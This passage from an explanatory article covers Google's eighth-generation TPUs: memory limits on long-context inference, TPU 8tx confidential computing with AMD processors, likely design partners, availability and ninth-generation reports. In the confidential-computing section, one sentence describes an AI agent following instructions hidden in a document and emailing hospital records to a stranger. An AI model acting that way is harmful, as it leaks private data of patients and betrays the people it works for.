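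If Google had doubled only the arithmetic, the user with the million-token prompt would wait 70 seconds instead of 140 for the answer to start, but it would still arrive at 40 tokens per second. If Google had doubled only the memory bandwidth, the user would still wait 140 seconds, and the answer would then arrive at 80 tokens per second. An AI agent that keeps opening new files and writing about them would face both delays each time.

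Memory capacity also limits how many users a chip can serve at once. TPU 8i can hold the 50 gigabytes of weights and one conversation of a million tokens, while a Max with 576 gigabytes can hold the weights and three such conversations. With three conversations, the chip would have to read 542 gigabytes per step, which limits each user to 32 tokens per second at the Max's bandwidth. At TPU 8i's bandwidth the limit would be 16, so extra capacity alone would let the chip serve more users, but slowly.

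Operators normally spread such a load over many chips, and many recent models reduce the work by limiting attention in most layers to nearby tokens. Two separate TPU 8i chips can also split a conversation between them. The Max adds a short path between the two, like the fast link between Ironwood's dies. Its advantage over two ordinary TPU 8i chips depends heavily on the speed of that path, which Google has not published.

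### TPU 8tx and confidential computing

TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, the training chip, but in a system meant mainly for inference. It replaces the torus network with Boardfly and Google's own Axion host processors with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC. TechRadar, citing the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, reports that the chip keeps TPU 8t's 12.6 petaFLOPS and 216 gigabytes of memory.

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks. To compute with the data, however, an ordinary server decrypts it in memory, where anyone who controls the server can in principle read it. That could be a cloud administrator, an intruder who has taken over the software that manages the server, or a technician with access to the machine. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the data out of their reach while the program runs.

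Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on patient records in somebody else's data centre. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The EPYC processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the server's other software can't obtain.
2. The processor checks the identity and security settings of each TPU before giving it direct access to the protected memory.
3. The hardware produces a signed report of its own identity and the software it has loaded. This step is called attestation.
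4. The hospital compares the report with what it expects, and only then sends the key that unlocks its records.

The same steps can protect the model. A company could release its weights only to hardware that passes the check, and the data centre's owner could not copy them.

The technology also keeps Google itself from seeing customers' data. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, said customers need confidence that their data stays private "even from the underlying infrastructure" (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). He also argued that the technology lowers the risk of physical operators reaching the data in third-party facilities. This risk has become more pressing because select customers will be able to put TPU 8tx in their own data centres, and Oracle will offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027.

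The protection has limits. AMD promises encryption in the host's memory and in transit, but hardware isolation while the TPU is working. Customers still have to trust the chipmakers, and TechRadar points out that key security details remain unpublished. Confidential computing also doesn't stop leaks through the application. For example, an AI agent could follow instructions hidden in a document and email the records to a stranger, even if the hardware works as intended.

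#### Why Google used AMD's processor

Google has not explained why it passed over Axion. TechRadar found a likely reason in Google's documentation, where all the confidential virtual machines run on AMD or Intel processors. Google's security engineers have also reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. Customers buy this product because they trust it, and Google would have had to establish trust in Axion from scratch.

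Google also chose an EPYC generation from 2024 over AMD's newer one. TPU 8t connects to its host through a fifth-generation PCIe link, so a host with sixth-generation PCIe would not speed up the connection. TechRadar, citing ServeTheHome, also ties the choice to Google's schedule for qualifying the system in 2027.

#### What the customer gives up

Google claims that TPU 8tx has as little as half the latency of TPU 8t and loses almost no performance to its security features. For inference, TPU 8i is the better comparison. If TPU 8tx reads its memory as fast as TPU 8t does, its limit for the 50-gigabyte model at the start of a conversation is 131 tokens per second, against 172 on TPU 8i. It also has a third of TPU 8i's SRAM, but it can do more arithmetic, which helps with training. Google also offers TPU 8tx for small-scale training, so a bank could adapt a model to its private data and then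 run it without moving the data to another cluster.

### Who designed the two systems

No source names a design partner for either system. Kitson describes Broadcom generally as Google's design partner and reports that Google wants more suppliers. Vahdat did not say whether these would include MediaTek or the American chip designer Marvell. AMD supplies the host processor for TPU 8tx but is not reported to have helped design its accelerator.

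Broadcom is the likely partner for TPU 8i Max, which consists of TPU 8i chips. MediaTek is probably the partner for TPU 8tx, which uses the chip that Tan and Counterpoint Research attribute to MediaTek. But the Max needs a new and larger package, and Google could have given that work to another company.

It is also unclear whether Broadcom's "TPU v8i" includes the Max. The shipments from May to July were probably the ordinary version, since Google announced the Max only in November and Bloomberg, which Kitson cites, puts its launch in 2027. The plans for 2027 are less clear, because Anthropic's five gigawatts of "v8i" are planned for the same year. At the estimated power draw, five gigawatts could run only half as many Max packages as TPU 8i chips, though the total amount of silicon would be the same. Anyone who estimates shipments by dividing revenue by a unit price needs to know which version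 Broadcom is counting.

### Shipment and availability

Broadcom shipped TPU 8i to Google, but customers can use the chip only once Google rents or sells it to them. In mid-November, Google's product page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "Coming soon", the phrase Vahdat had used for the first two in April.

If TPU 8i follows Ironwood's timetable, counting from TPU 8i's announcement in April, it would enter preview in late November 2026 and become generally available in the spring of 2027. A history of TPUs attached to one of Google's programming tutorials lists Ironwood as generally available in late 2025, but the release notes show only a preview at that time.

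General availability doesn't guarantee that a buyer can get a chip, either. Kitson reports that customers have already reserved all existing TPU inventory. Independent test results may take even longer. SemiAnalysis published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood in September 2026, more than five months after the chip's general release.

Google may well be using TPU 8i for its own services already. heise online reported in April that eighth-generation systems should be operational later in 2026, and Broadcom planned high-volume deliveries to Google from August. Internal use by November is therefore likely, but it is not certain, because delivered chips can wait months for a building or a power connection.

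Reports on TPU 8tx seem to conflict. AMD said in November that its processors "are now powering" the system's hosts, while Bloomberg reported a launch in 2027. Both can be right if AMD meant machines that Google is still testing. Many of the new systems may never appear in Google's cloud. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) describes them as better suited to private data centres.

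### Reports about the ninth generation

Google's product page listed no ninth-generation TPU in mid-November, and the information circulating about one comes from supply-chain reports. These mention two code names, Humufish and Triggerfish, and an exclusive order for MediaTek. According to the reports, the generation is expected in 2027 with HBM4E, a faster successor to HBM4.

With HBM4E, a ninth-generation chip could read its memory more than twice as fast as TPU 8i at the same capacity, without the second chip that the Max needs. Even Rubin's HBM4 is more than twice as fast as the same amount of HBM3E in TPU 8i.

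The exclusive order is harder to interpret, but it more plausibly covers one of two chips than the whole generation. An order for the whole generation would be hard to reconcile with Broadcom's contract to develop and supply future TPUs, and with Tan's statement that Broadcom is developing successive generations with Google. An order for one chip would fit both and repeat the eighth generation's division of work, though Tan didn't say in that statement which chips Broadcom is working on. The code names are also uncertain, since most reports in April attached Sunfish and Zebrafish to the wrong chips.

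Other evidence points to 2028 for large volumes. MediaTek's second AI chip is due early that year, although MediaTek has not identified it as a TPU. Google has also reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). Intel's EMIB method joins neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it doesn't need the large common base that most CoWoS packages use. James describes it as the only credible alternative to TSMC's packaging lines, which are sold out through 2027. In June, the memory maker SK hynix was still testing whether its HBM works with EMIB, so the booking depends on a process not yet fully proven for this use.

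Regulatory filings show that Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $150 billion of TPUs between 2028 and 2031, Kitson reports. TPU 8i will be two to five years old by then, so much of that money would presumably go to its successors. The only information about the tenth generation is a rumour, which SemiAnalysis passed on in August, that Google was working with AMD on a TPU, possibly with processor cores in the same package.

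The table lists Google's TPU line as of mid-November 2026. Google does not name its partners, so the names given for the eighth generation come from Tan and Counterpoint Research.

| Chip | Purpose | Reported partner | Announced | Shipping | Rentable from Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | Training and inference | Broadcom | April 2025 | In high volume to Google and Anthropic, May to July 2026 | Since 31 March 2026 |
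| TPU 8t | Large-scale training | MediaTek | 22 April 2026 | Probably since September 2026, when MediaTek's first AI accelerator began shipping | "Coming soon" |
| TPU 8i | Inference and reinforcement learning | Broadcom | 22 April 2026 | Since May to July 2026, to Google | "Coming soon" |
| TPU 8i Max | Inference with long contexts | None named; probably Broadcom | 9 November 2026 | Launch reported for 2027 | "Coming soon" |
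| TPU 8tx | Confidential inference and small-scale training | None named; probably MediaTek for the accelerator | 9 November 2026 | Launch reported for 2027 | "Coming soon" |
| Ninth generation (supply-chain reports) | Unknown | MediaTek for at least one chip; Broadcom is developing later TPUs too | Not announced | 2027, with large volumes more likely in 2028 | – |
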